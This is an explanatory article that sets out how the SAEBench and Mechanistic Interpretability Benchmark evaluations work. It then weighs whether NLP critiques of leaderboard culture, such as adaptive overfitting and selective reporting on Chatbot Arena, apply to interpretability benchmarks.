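# Critiques of leaderboard culture in NLP and what they predict for interpretability benchmarks

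## What SAEBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measure

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, data and scoring rules for comparing methods, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of those methods by score. Much of the research in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, relies on both. Some NLP researchers have long objected that competing for the top score misleads their field. Mechanistic interpretability, the newer study of how trained neural networks work internally, acquired shared benchmarks in 2025. The two main ones are SAEBench, which compares tools called sparse autoencoders, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which compares methods for finding where in a model a given computation happens. Whether the NLP criticisms apply to these two benchmarks depends on what they measure.

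### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and its activation vectors have 2,304 entries. Any information the model has computed about a token, such as that it is in a French sentence or is part of a surname, must be encoded in those numbers.

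*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, explains that many researchers looked for alternatives to reading activation vectors one entry at a time because single units seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The favoured explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can hold more concepts than it has dimensions if each concept gets its own direction in the space of activation vectors and only a few concepts are present at a time. Older techniques such as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, return at most one direction per dimension, so they would find too few if the hypothesis is right.

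A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to find more. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the paper that presents the full benchmark, write the basic form in two lines:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector. The first line, the encoder, multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and applies ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. The result, $h$, is much longer than $x$, and most of its entries are zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_D$ is one direction in the dictionary, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its entry in $h$ and adds them up to produce $\hat{x}$, an approximate copy of $x$.

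A latent is one unit of the dictionary, with its direction and its activation. An SAE with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B has about 28 directions for every dimension of its input vector.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second adds up the activations of all latents, so that switching a latent on costs something, and the number $\lambda$ sets the price. Without the second term the SAE could use thousands of latents for every token and nobody would be able to read the result. (Training also holds the columns of $W_D$ to a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could dodge the penalty by shrinking the activations and stretching the directions to match.)

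Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active per token, low. Training penalizes the sum of activations instead, because a count has no useful gradient. Raising $\lambda$ lowers L0, which makes the SAE sparser but its copy less accurate. Each SAE architecture can therefore produce a range of SAEs, from sparse and inaccurate to dense and accurate.

### The missing answer key

Training of this kind always yields a dictionary, but its entries may not be the concepts the model uses, and nobody has a list of those concepts to check them against. A translation benchmark can at least compare a system's output with a competent human's translation. Not even Google's engineers have a comparable reference for what Gemma-2-2B represents at layer 12, because those representations came from training rather than design.

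Sharkey and colleagues note that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a "feature", the thing an SAE is supposed to recover. Many researchers call the dictionary entries "latents", partly to avoid assuming that they are features. Researchers also cannot treat a list of sensible human concepts as the ground truth, because a model may not use those concepts. The review describes a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers recognised only afterwards.

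Some settings do have a known set of features. For example, a model trained on the moves of a board game has to track the board, and the researcher knows where the pieces are. Metrics that rely on these known features do not transfer to language models.

Researchers judge SAEs by proxy metrics, measurable scores that stand in for a quality they cannot measure directly. For some years they usually compared architectures on fidelity (the accuracy of the SAE's copy) and sparsity (L0), plotting one against the other and preferring the architecture with the higher curve. This method needs no labels, but it can be badly misleading. Karvonen and colleagues give the limiting case of an SAE with an infinitely large dictionary and an L0 of 1. It could store one latent for every possible input vector and copy each of them perfectly, but a person reading it would learn nothing about how the model organises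 information. Real SAEs are far from that limit, but the example shows that a better curve does not guarantee a better dictionary.

### SAEBench and its simpler metrics

SAEBench uses eight different metrics, on the view that no ideal metric is available and a varied set is the next best thing. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs to evaluate with these metrics. The SAEs cover seven architectures, three dictionary sizes (roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target levels of L0, from 20 to 640. Each was trained on activations from a middle layer of either Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M, a much smaller model that researchers built for such experiments. The training data and its order were the same for every SAE, so the data cannot explain a difference in score.

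The architectures differ mostly in how they keep latents inactive. The ReLU SAE is the basic form described above. TopK keeps only the few largest activations for each token, while BatchTopK applies the same average limit across a batch, so complicated tokens can use more latents. JumpReLU zeroes any activation below a learned threshold. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and P-anneal changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training. The Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires the small ones to reconstruct the vector on their own. This pushes broad concepts into the inner dictionaries and finer distinctions into the remaining latents.

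Many of the scores depend on L0, so Karvonen and colleagues advise anyone testing a new architecture to train it at several L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. If only two SAEs are compared, one may score higher merely because it is denser.

Five of the eight metrics need only a short description.

*Loss recovered* is the traditional fidelity score. The evaluator replaces an activation vector in the running model with the SAE's copy and measures how well the model still predicts the next token. A score of 0 means the copy does no better than a vector of zeros, and 1 means the model predicts as well as it does untouched. The score is $(H^* - H_0)/(H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0)$, where $H^*$, $H_0$ and $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ are the prediction losses with the copy, with zeros and with the original vector.

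*Automated interpretability* uses a second language model as a judge. The judge receives passages on which a latent is active, writes a description of the latent, and then predicts from the description alone which of 14 other passages will activate it. The score is the accuracy of those predictions over a sample of 1,000 latents.

*RAVEL* tests whether one fact about an entity can be edited without changing others. The evaluator copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

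*Feature absorption* is a known failure of SAEs that the benchmark measures using the first letters of words. In *SAEBench*, the web post that first announced the project, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) give the example of one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Because "short" starts with S, the SAE can activate one fewer latent by encoding the first letter in the "short" latent and leaving the general one off. The general latent then unexpectedly stays off for some words that start with S. The metric measures how much of the first-letter information is in these other latents, and the benchmark reports one minus that amount so that higher is better.

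*Unlearning* measures whether an SAE can help remove knowledge from a model. The evaluator finds latents that are active on hazardous biology texts but rarely on ordinary ones, sets them to negative values, and records how far the model's accuracy on biology questions falls. The score comes from the best setting that keeps accuracy on unrelated subjects above 99 per cent.

### Three metrics step by step

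The remaining three metrics, k-sparse probing, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), all rely on probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a labelled concept, such as whether a short biography describes a nurse. If the probe succeeds, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to detect the concept. The three metrics measure how cleanly the SAE separates that information into latents.

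**K-sparse probing** is the most direct. Take a set of biographies, some of nurses and some not, and run each through the model and then the SAE. Average each latent's activation over the tokens of a biography, so that every biography becomes one list of latent values. For each latent, compute the gap between its mean on the nurse biographies and its mean on the others:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{h}_i^{\,\mathrm{nurse}} - \bar{h}_i^{\,\mathrm{other}}$$

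Sparse probing keeps the $k$ latents with the largest gaps, trains a logistic regression (a standard two-way classifier) on those alone, and reports its accuracy on unseen biographies. With $k = 1$, a high score means that a single latent nearly works as a nurse detector, even though the SAE's training used no nurse labels. SAEBench repeats this with $k$ of 1, 2 and 5 on 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions, product reviews, spoken languages, programming languages and news topics. The software's documentation, SAE Bench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, lists a second version of sparse probing added since the paper.

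People want to use latents to remove concepts as well as detect them. SCR and TPP test whether turning off a concept's latents removes that concept while leaving everything else unchanged. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced both metrics. They build on SHIFT, a technique in which a person inspects the latents that influence a classifier and turns off those irrelevant to its task.

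**Spurious correlation removal** tests whether an SAE can be used to repair a biased probe without retraining it. For example, a probe is trained to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Because profession and gender always coincide in this set, the probe learns to use both. It then makes mistakes on female professors and male nurses when tested on a balanced set with all four combinations.

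To do that, the evaluator has to know which latents carry gender. A second probe, trained on gender alone, supplies the answer. Each latent $i$ gets an attribution score

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot p)\,(\bar{h}_i^{\,\mathrm{pos}} - \bar{h}_i^{\,\mathrm{neg}})$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's direction in the dictionary, $p$ is the direction that the gender probe reads, and the bracket on the right is the difference between the latent's mean activation on the biographies of one gender and of the other. A latent scores high only if it points the way the probe reads and is also more active for one gender. A latent that is on all the time for everybody drops out, whatever its direction.

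The evaluator then sets the highest-scoring latents to zero. SAEBench tries sets of 5 to 500 latents and presents its main results for 20, which is about as many as a person could inspect by hand. Since the SAE's copy of the vector was never perfect, the evaluator also adds back the part that the copy missed, so that only the chosen latents have changed. The biased probe now reads the edited vectors from the balanced set, and the score is

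$$S_{\mathrm{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the probe's accuracy at telling professors from nurses before the edit, $A_{\mathrm{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the edit, and $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained properly on profession from the start. As an invented example, suppose the biased probe gets 60 per cent right, the proper one gets 95 per cent, and the edit raises the biased probe to 81 per cent. The score is 21/35, or 0.6, which means the edit closed three fifths of the gap. If the gender latents also carried information about profession, zeroing them would improve accuracy less and could even reduce it, making the score negative.

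The original version used a language model to filter out candidate latents that seemed relevant to the profession. Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, and they dropped the filter from SAEBench to save money and avoid the language model's biases.

**Targeted probe perturbation** does not need two labels that coincide, so it works on any dataset that sorts texts into classes. SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five categories of product review. For each class, the evaluator trains a probe and uses the attribution score to pick the latents that contribute most to it. The evaluator then zeroes the latents for one class, re-tests all five probes, and repeats this for each class. If dentists have their own latents, zeroing them should lower the dentist probe's accuracy and barely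 change the accuracy of the others.

Write $A_j$ for the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ for its accuracy once the latents for class $i$ are off. The score is the average damage to the matching probe minus the average damage to the rest:

$$S_{\mathrm{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

If each class's own probe loses 25 percentage points and every other probe loses 2, TPP is 0.23. (The SAEBench paper prints the two differences the other way round, which would give a good SAE a negative score. The surrounding text leaves no doubt that higher is better.)

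Setting latents to zero is a stricter test than pushing a few of them hard, as the unlearning metric does. A strong push on one latent can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over fifty, whereas zeroing works only if the evaluator has found nearly all the latents that carry the concept. But with 20 latents per concept, SCR and TPP together test only a few hundred of the 65,000 latents in a dictionary. Both metrics also rely on the assumption that a good dictionary should contain concepts such as "gender" and "dentist", and Karvonen and colleagues concede that such human concepts may not match what the model represents. An SAE that accurately captured a model's less familiar way of categorising biographies would therefore score lower.

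### No single score

SAEBench has no overall winner because Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine its eight metrics into one number. The metrics run on different scales, some are noisier than others, and someone who wants readable latents has different priorities from someone who wants an accurate reconstruction of the activations. Any weighting would be arbitrary and would hide the trade-offs the benchmark is meant to show. Instead of a ranking, they offer a website where readers can plot any metric against L0 for any of the SAEs.

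This means SAEBench has no leaderboard in the strict sense, though the designer of a new SAE can still report only the columns that look best. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) has since audited how far the individual columns can be trusted.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB covers more than SAEs. It evaluates methods for locating either the parts of a model that carry out a task or the place where the model stores a particular intermediate result. Each of these two problems has its own track and leaderboard.

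Both tracks use four tasks. The first is indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The second is arithmetic with two-digit numbers. The third is a simple multiple-choice task in which the prompt contains the answer, so the model only has to find the matching letter. The fourth is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions. Before MIB, interpretability researchers had studied the first two tasks in detail and the other two much less.

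The models range from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, through Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Gemma-2 2B to Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark pairs each task only with models that can do it, since there is little point in looking for the mechanism behind an ability a model lacks. The circuit track adds a small artificial model trained to solve the task by a mechanism chosen in advance, which makes it the only one whose correct mechanism is known.

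Every prompt comes with counterfactual prompts, variants that change the right answer in a controlled way. Researchers develop and check their methods on public data, then submit them to a leaderboard that ranks submissions by their scores on private test sets. Because entrants never see the private sets, this guards against the simplest kind of cheating, deliberate or not, which is adjusting a method until it fits the test examples.

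### The circuit track

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. MIB treats the model as a network of components, such as attention heads (which move information between tokens), with connections that carry one component's output to another. A method scores each connection by importance, and the top-scoring connections, up to a chosen limit, form the circuit.

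To test a circuit, the evaluator leaves its connections alone and corrupts all the others, by feeding them the values they would have had on a counterfactual prompt. In the example about Mary and John, the counterfactual might be a sentence in which "John" is the right answer. If the circuit does the work, the model should still lean towards "Mary" although everything outside the circuit now carries information from the wrong sentence. The measure of leaning, $m$, is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two names. Faithfulness puts it on a common scale:

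$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$N$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which every connection is corrupted. Suppose the whole model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John", the empty circuit scores "Mary" 4 points below "John", and a circuit with a tenth of the connections scores "Mary" 2 points above "John". That circuit's faithfulness is $(2+4)/(4+4)$, or 0.75.

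A single value of $f$ depends on how large a circuit the researcher chose to report, and a big enough circuit is always faithful. MIB therefore measures $f$ at a fixed series of sizes, from a thousandth of the connections up to all of them, and summarises the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under it, where higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, where lower is better. With $C_k$ for the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the connections,

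$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert\,dk$$

The two scores give different information only because $f$ can go above 1. Models contain components that work against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can give "Mary" a larger lead than the whole model does. If her lead is 5 points in the circuit and 4 in the whole model, $f$ is 1.125. CPR rewards the excess and CMD penalises it. CPR therefore suits a researcher who wants to find the parts that produce good performance, while CMD suits one who wants a faithful account of what the model does, including the parts that work against the right answer. Both integrals use a linear scale for circuit size, so circuits with less than a hundredth of the connections, the ones a person might hope to understand, occupy only a hundredth of the range.

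### The causal variable track

The other track concerns what a model stores at one place. It starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm the model follows. For two-digit addition, the obvious hypothesis is that the model follows the algorithm taught in school, which is to add the ones digits, carry a one if their sum is ten or more, then add the tens digits and the carry. The carry is a causal variable, a concept in the hypothesised algorithm that an interpretability method tries to locate in the model.

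In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In the counterfactual, 30 + 47, the ones digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 77. Replacing only the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second would make the tens digit 3 and the answer 32. Neither sum gives 32 when added correctly, so that answer is good evidence that the carry was replaced.

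An interchange intervention does the same inside the model. The experimenter runs the model on both sums, then repeats the first run with part of the hidden vector replaced at a chosen layer and token. The replacement is the same part of the vector from the second run, which supposedly holds the carry. An output of 32 supports the hypothesis. If the output is still 42, either the transplanted part did not hold the carry or the model does not use it there. An output of 37 would suggest that the transplanted part also held the ones digit, and 77 that it held the whole sum.

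The carry need not occupy particular entries of the hidden vector, so MIB lets each method supply a featurizer, a function $F$ that maps the vector into new coordinates in which concepts may be separate, and choose which coordinates hold the variable. With $u = F(h)$ for the original run and $u' = F(h')$ for the counterfactual, the evaluator takes the chosen coordinates from $u'$ and the rest from $u$, converts the result back with $F^{-1}$, and resumes the computation. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such pairs on which the model's output matches what the algorithm gives under the same swap. Some pairs have the same carry on both sides, as with 17 + 25 and 38 + 46, where the answer should stay at 42, and a method that disrupts the model indiscriminately does badly on those.

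MIB comes with five reference methods. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a supervised method that learns the directions that carry the variable. It rotates the space of hidden vectors, swaps a fixed number of the rotated coordinates, and compares the model's output with the algorithm's prediction (32, in the example). It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure also used to train neural networks, until the output and the prediction agree as often as possible. Differential binary masking (DBM) learns only which of the hidden vector's original dimensions to swap, without rotating the space.

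The PCA and SAE baselines first change the coordinates, to principal components and SAE latents respectively, and then learn a mask over them in the same way. The last baseline swaps the full vector and involves no learning. Its score is what someone could get by finding the right layer and token without knowing anything about the vector's internal structure.

SAEBench thus compares an SAE only with other SAEs and some crude stand-ins, while MIB also compares it with a method that uses labelled examples to learn directions specifically for the carry. The SAE's dictionary is learned beforehand without any labels for carries, and the labels are then used only to choose among its existing entries. The mask can find the carry if it is in the dictionary, but no choice of entries will recover it cleanly if the dictionary has scattered it over hundreds of latents or lost it in the reconstruction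 error. Using the plain dimensions of the hidden vector avoids that loss, since they keep all of the vector's information.

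## Why leaderboards are said to mislead, and whether the reasoning carries over

SAEBench and MIB both give researchers numbers to improve. The NLP critics worry about what happens when many people set out to improve the same number, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark score is an imperfect stand-in for the quality that researchers care about.
2. Publication and prestige go to people who raise the score.
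3. Researchers therefore put their effort into whatever raises the score most cheaply.
4. So scores rise faster than quality, and a higher score becomes weaker evidence of a better method.

The critics call this behaviour state-of-the-art chasing, meaning research whose main aim and evidence is a higher benchmark score than the previous best.

The conclusion also assumes that the easiest way to raise the score is not to build a better method. Suppose a week spent improving the method gains one point and a week spent trying random seeds gains a tenth of a point. Competition will then produce better methods, even if the score is imperfect and the competitors are vain. If the gains are reversed, it will produce lucky seeds. Most of the evidence on both sides bears on how much each approach raises the score for the same effort.

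### What a score leaves out

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviews 107 papers that examine evaluation across subfields of machine learning. It distinguishes a task, an abstract aim such as translating German into English, from a learning problem, which is one dataset with one metric. A measured improvement has internal validity if it is real on the learning problem, and external validity if it carries over to the task or to other learning problems.

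BLEU scores in machine translation are an example of an internal failure. BLEU measures the overlap between a machine's translation and a human's, and it depends on settings that papers often leave out, such as how the text was split into words. Changing those settings can move the score by 1.8 points, far more than the 0.14 points that separated the top two systems on one translation dataset. Medical imaging has an example of an external failure. Training first on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, helps a model read chest X-rays, but models with higher ImageNet scores are not reliably better at reading them.

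For SAEBench, the internal question is whether one SAE really beats another on the 35 probing tasks. The external question is whether a dictionary that separates nurses from professors is also good for studying the rest of what the model represents, which nobody can settle directly because there is no answer key.

An accurate score can also omit things that people need. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) borrow the concept of utility from economics, where it means the benefit a consumer gets from a product. Someone who uses a language model benefits from its accuracy, speed, small size, fairness and robustness to unusual input. On most leaderboards only accuracy counts, and a gain in accuracy counts only if it changes the ranking. In their example, a simple word-counting model gets 78 per cent on one task, an older neural network 81 and the best large model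 92. A small, fast model with 85 per cent might suit many users, but building it would not put anyone at the top of the leaderboard.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that people built more efficient models anyway. DistilBERT, for example, is a version of the language model BERT that is 40 per cent smaller and 60 per cent faster but keeps 97 per cent of BERT's performance. People wanted it for reasons unrelated to rank, so a leaderboard presumably distorts a field less when such outside demand is strong. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose publishing figures for size, speed and energy use and letting each reader weight them. SAEBench's website comes close to that design, since it plots any metric and gives no overall ranking.

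MIB is closer to the older pattern. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition on it in 2025. The organisers, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, note in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that they did not compare the methods' running times, so a slow method ranks equally with a fast one that has the same score.

### Where the pressure comes from

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows computer scientist Moritz Hardt's phrase the "iron rule" of machine learning for the principle that a new algorithm is justified largely by beating the state of the art on a relevant benchmark. Peer review helps enforce this rule. By 2022, the leading NLP conferences relied heavily on software to match papers with reviewers and required authors, including students, to review. A reviewer who knows little about a paper's subject can still check whether its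 score beats the previous best, so authors who can't count on an expert reviewer have good reason to emphasize a record score.

Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, argue that the incentive to report state-of-the-art results often leads to bad practices that fall short of fraud. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, gathered about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They found repeated objections to competitive and commercial pressure. However, the number of objections doesn't show how much harm this pressure does, and most of the publications concern benchmarks for models rather than for research tools.

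Some critics object to competing for higher scores even when the scores are sound. They argue that a field learns little from a series of rising scores without an explanation of what produced them, and that the competition discourages people such as linguists, whose contributions don't show up in the scores. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, asks participants to sign a form that forbids them to advertise their results. The organisers of one TREC track grouped entries by type of method, which was more useful than naming the winning team because it showed that systems built on large language models beat other neural networks, which in turn beat traditional search.

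### Goodhart's law and leaked test data

Goodhart's law is the maxim that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It doesn't specify a mechanism, effect size or timescale, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against it. The argument against state-of-the-art chasing is narrower because it includes claims about who applies the pressure and how researchers respond. Those claims could be false of a particular field, where researchers may be rewarded for something other than top scores, or shortcuts may take more effort than honest work.

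Training on test data is a separate problem from state-of-the-art chasing. A model that was trained on the test questions will score too high even if nobody was competing, and this can happen by accident when the training text is scraped from the web. State-of-the-art chasing can produce misleading scores without any such leak. A researcher who never sees a test answer might try forty settings of a method and publish the one with the best test score. The researcher has learned only forty scores from the test set, but picking the best of them may be enough to make the published score misleading.

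### How much damage test-set reuse could do

Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting, and they can say how bad it could get. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, state the two standard results. Take a test set of $n$ examples and $k$ methods, and ask how far the measured accuracy of any of them might lie from its true accuracy. If somebody fixed all $k$ methods before seeing a single score, the largest error grows roughly as

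$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}}$$

If each new method may depend on the scores of earlier ones, it can grow as fast as

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

For 10 methods and 1,000 examples, the first expression gives about 5 percentage points and the second gives 10. Both omit constant factors, so they indicate only scale. With the constants included, there is a 95 per cent chance that all ten fixed methods score within 5.5 points of their true accuracy. For 1,000 methods, the first expression rises only to 8 points, while the second reaches 100 and so provides no guarantee.

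A hypothetical example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions were set by coin flips, so no method has a true accuracy above 50 per cent. If 100 sets of random answers are submitted, the best will score about 54 per cent. Another entrant could reverse the answers in every set that scored below 50 per cent, then take a majority vote across all 100 sets. That vote would score about 60 per cent, because each score gives a little information about the answers and the vote combines it. On fresh questions, both entries would drop to about 50 per cent.

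Real benchmarks have held up far better than this. ImageNet's standard test set has 50,000 images, and researchers have evaluated models on it thousands of times. When Feldman and colleagues attacked it with 5,000 queries, their best method gained about 3 points, compared with the roughly 32 predicted by $\sqrt{k/n}$. One reason is that ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so ruling out one wrong label barely narrows down the right one. Feldman and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes.

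SAEBench's sparse probing tasks are all yes-or-no questions, where this protection is weakest. But the answers have to come from a dictionary trained without labels and can't be submitted directly, which rules out anything as simple as the voting trick.

### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

To test this worry, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could, then re-tested models from a decade of research. Every model was less accurate on the new sets, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

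A fall like that can have three causes. Write $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ for a model's error on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ for its error on the whole populations of images from which the two sets came. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the part due to tuning on the old test set. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new images are harder. The third is chance variation in drawing the new sample, which is about one percentage point in either direction with 10,000 new ImageNet images.

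To separate the effect of tuning from that of difficulty, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Newer models followed more years of tuning on the same images, so adaptive overfitting should have made them lose more accuracy on the new test sets, but they lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4 per cent to 95.5, while one that used an older technique fell from 85.6 to 73.1. The most likely explanation is that the new images were slightly harder.

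The overall order of the models barely changed, but it was less stable at the top. The first-placed ImageNet model came third on the new images, and the fourth-placed model, which had been 0.4 points behind it, came first.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied a much larger set of natural experiments on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle splits each test set in two, shows entrants their scores on one part throughout the competition, and uses the other part only to decide the final ranking. If entrants overfit the visible part, their scores should be lower on the hidden part. Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of this across 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Even among the top submissions, the gap was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

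They conclude that entrants found it easier to make genuine progress than to overfit substantially. This counters the weakest part of the critics' argument, the assumption that shortcuts are easier than improvement. The exceptions were competitions with unusual data. In one, the two parts of the test set were not comparable; in another, the data came from only seven people; and in a third, the visible test set had 90 examples.

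Even Liao and colleagues, whose paper catalogues evaluation failures, accept that a decade of reuse did little damage to the popular benchmarks, though they warn that most of the evidence comes from classification. Hardt, whose group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems studies why benchmarks work, accepts the standard criticisms but argues that benchmarks succeeded anyway because rankings replicate even though absolute scores do not. His most striking evidence is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images built to match ImageNet in size but differ from it as much as possible in other ways. When researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era architectures on ImageNot, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

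If Hardt is right, benchmarks are mainly useful for ranking models, and the field can do without the scores that critics call inflated. But he qualifies this claim, because combining many tasks into a single ranking makes the ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes. On popular multi-task benchmarks, adding a weak model can reorder the leaders. SAEBench avoids this problem by not combining its eight metrics. Constantly renewing the test set is not a sure solution either. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

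### Publishing only the best result

A more recent and more serious case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model there and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

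The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good. With $\hat\beta_k$ for the measured score of version $k$ out of $N$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat\beta_1, \ldots, \hat\beta_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

To see the effect in practice, Singh and colleagues entered the same model in the Arena twice under different names. The two entries scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a company that competes on the Arena.

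In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that each of these scores was uncertain by about 20 points, so the gap between the identical entries was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The more important dispute is over how large the gain is. Singh and colleagues put their simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. These figures cannot both describe the same simulation. LMArena replies that the figure depends on a variance the researchers chose, and estimates the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also expects the gain to fade as new votes arrive. This is a good defence of a leaderboard that keeps measuring after publication, but it does not apply to a table in a research paper, which gets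 no new votes.

Singh and colleagues also trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. Raising Arena's share of the training data from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from Arena prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and an automated judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the Arena itself. Still, critics of leaderboards predict this pattern of a large gain on one test and little improvement elsewhere.

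The Kaggle and Arena findings are compatible. Picking the best of many tries gives an advantage when the noise is large compared with the real differences between entries. The most popular Kaggle competition had about 249,000 examples in its visible test set, so luck had little effect on scores. On the Arena, neighbouring models often differ by less than the uncertainty in their scores.

### How much pressure there is in interpretability

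Very few teams have competed on MIB compared with the participation in popular machine learning benchmarks. Arad and colleagues report that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two in the causal variable track. The most popular Kaggle competition drew more than 35,000 submissions, and over 15,000 papers use CIFAR-10. Even the count of four teams overstates independent participation in MIB, because the causal variable team and one of the circuit teams had nearly the same members, and two of the organisers belonged to another circuit team.

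The example above used ten methods and 1,000 test examples, the size of MIB's private test sets for indirect object identification and arithmetic. The bounds apply directly to the causal variable track, where the score is a proportion. Circuit faithfulness can exceed 1, so it would need a different calculation. With so few entrants and tests of that size, there is little reason to expect much damage from reuse. The risk is greater for the multiple-choice task, which has 50 private test questions, fewer than the 90 that made one Kaggle competition an outlier. For ten methods on that task, the two expressions give 21 and 45 percentage points.

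The rewards also look modest. No circuit method led on both scores. One team's combination of existing methods led on CPR, which scores how well a method finds components that produce good performance. Another team's more careful selection of connections led on CMD, which scores how closely the circuit matches the whole model. SAEBench has no ranking, so any pressure to score well comes from the results tables in papers that introduce new SAEs.

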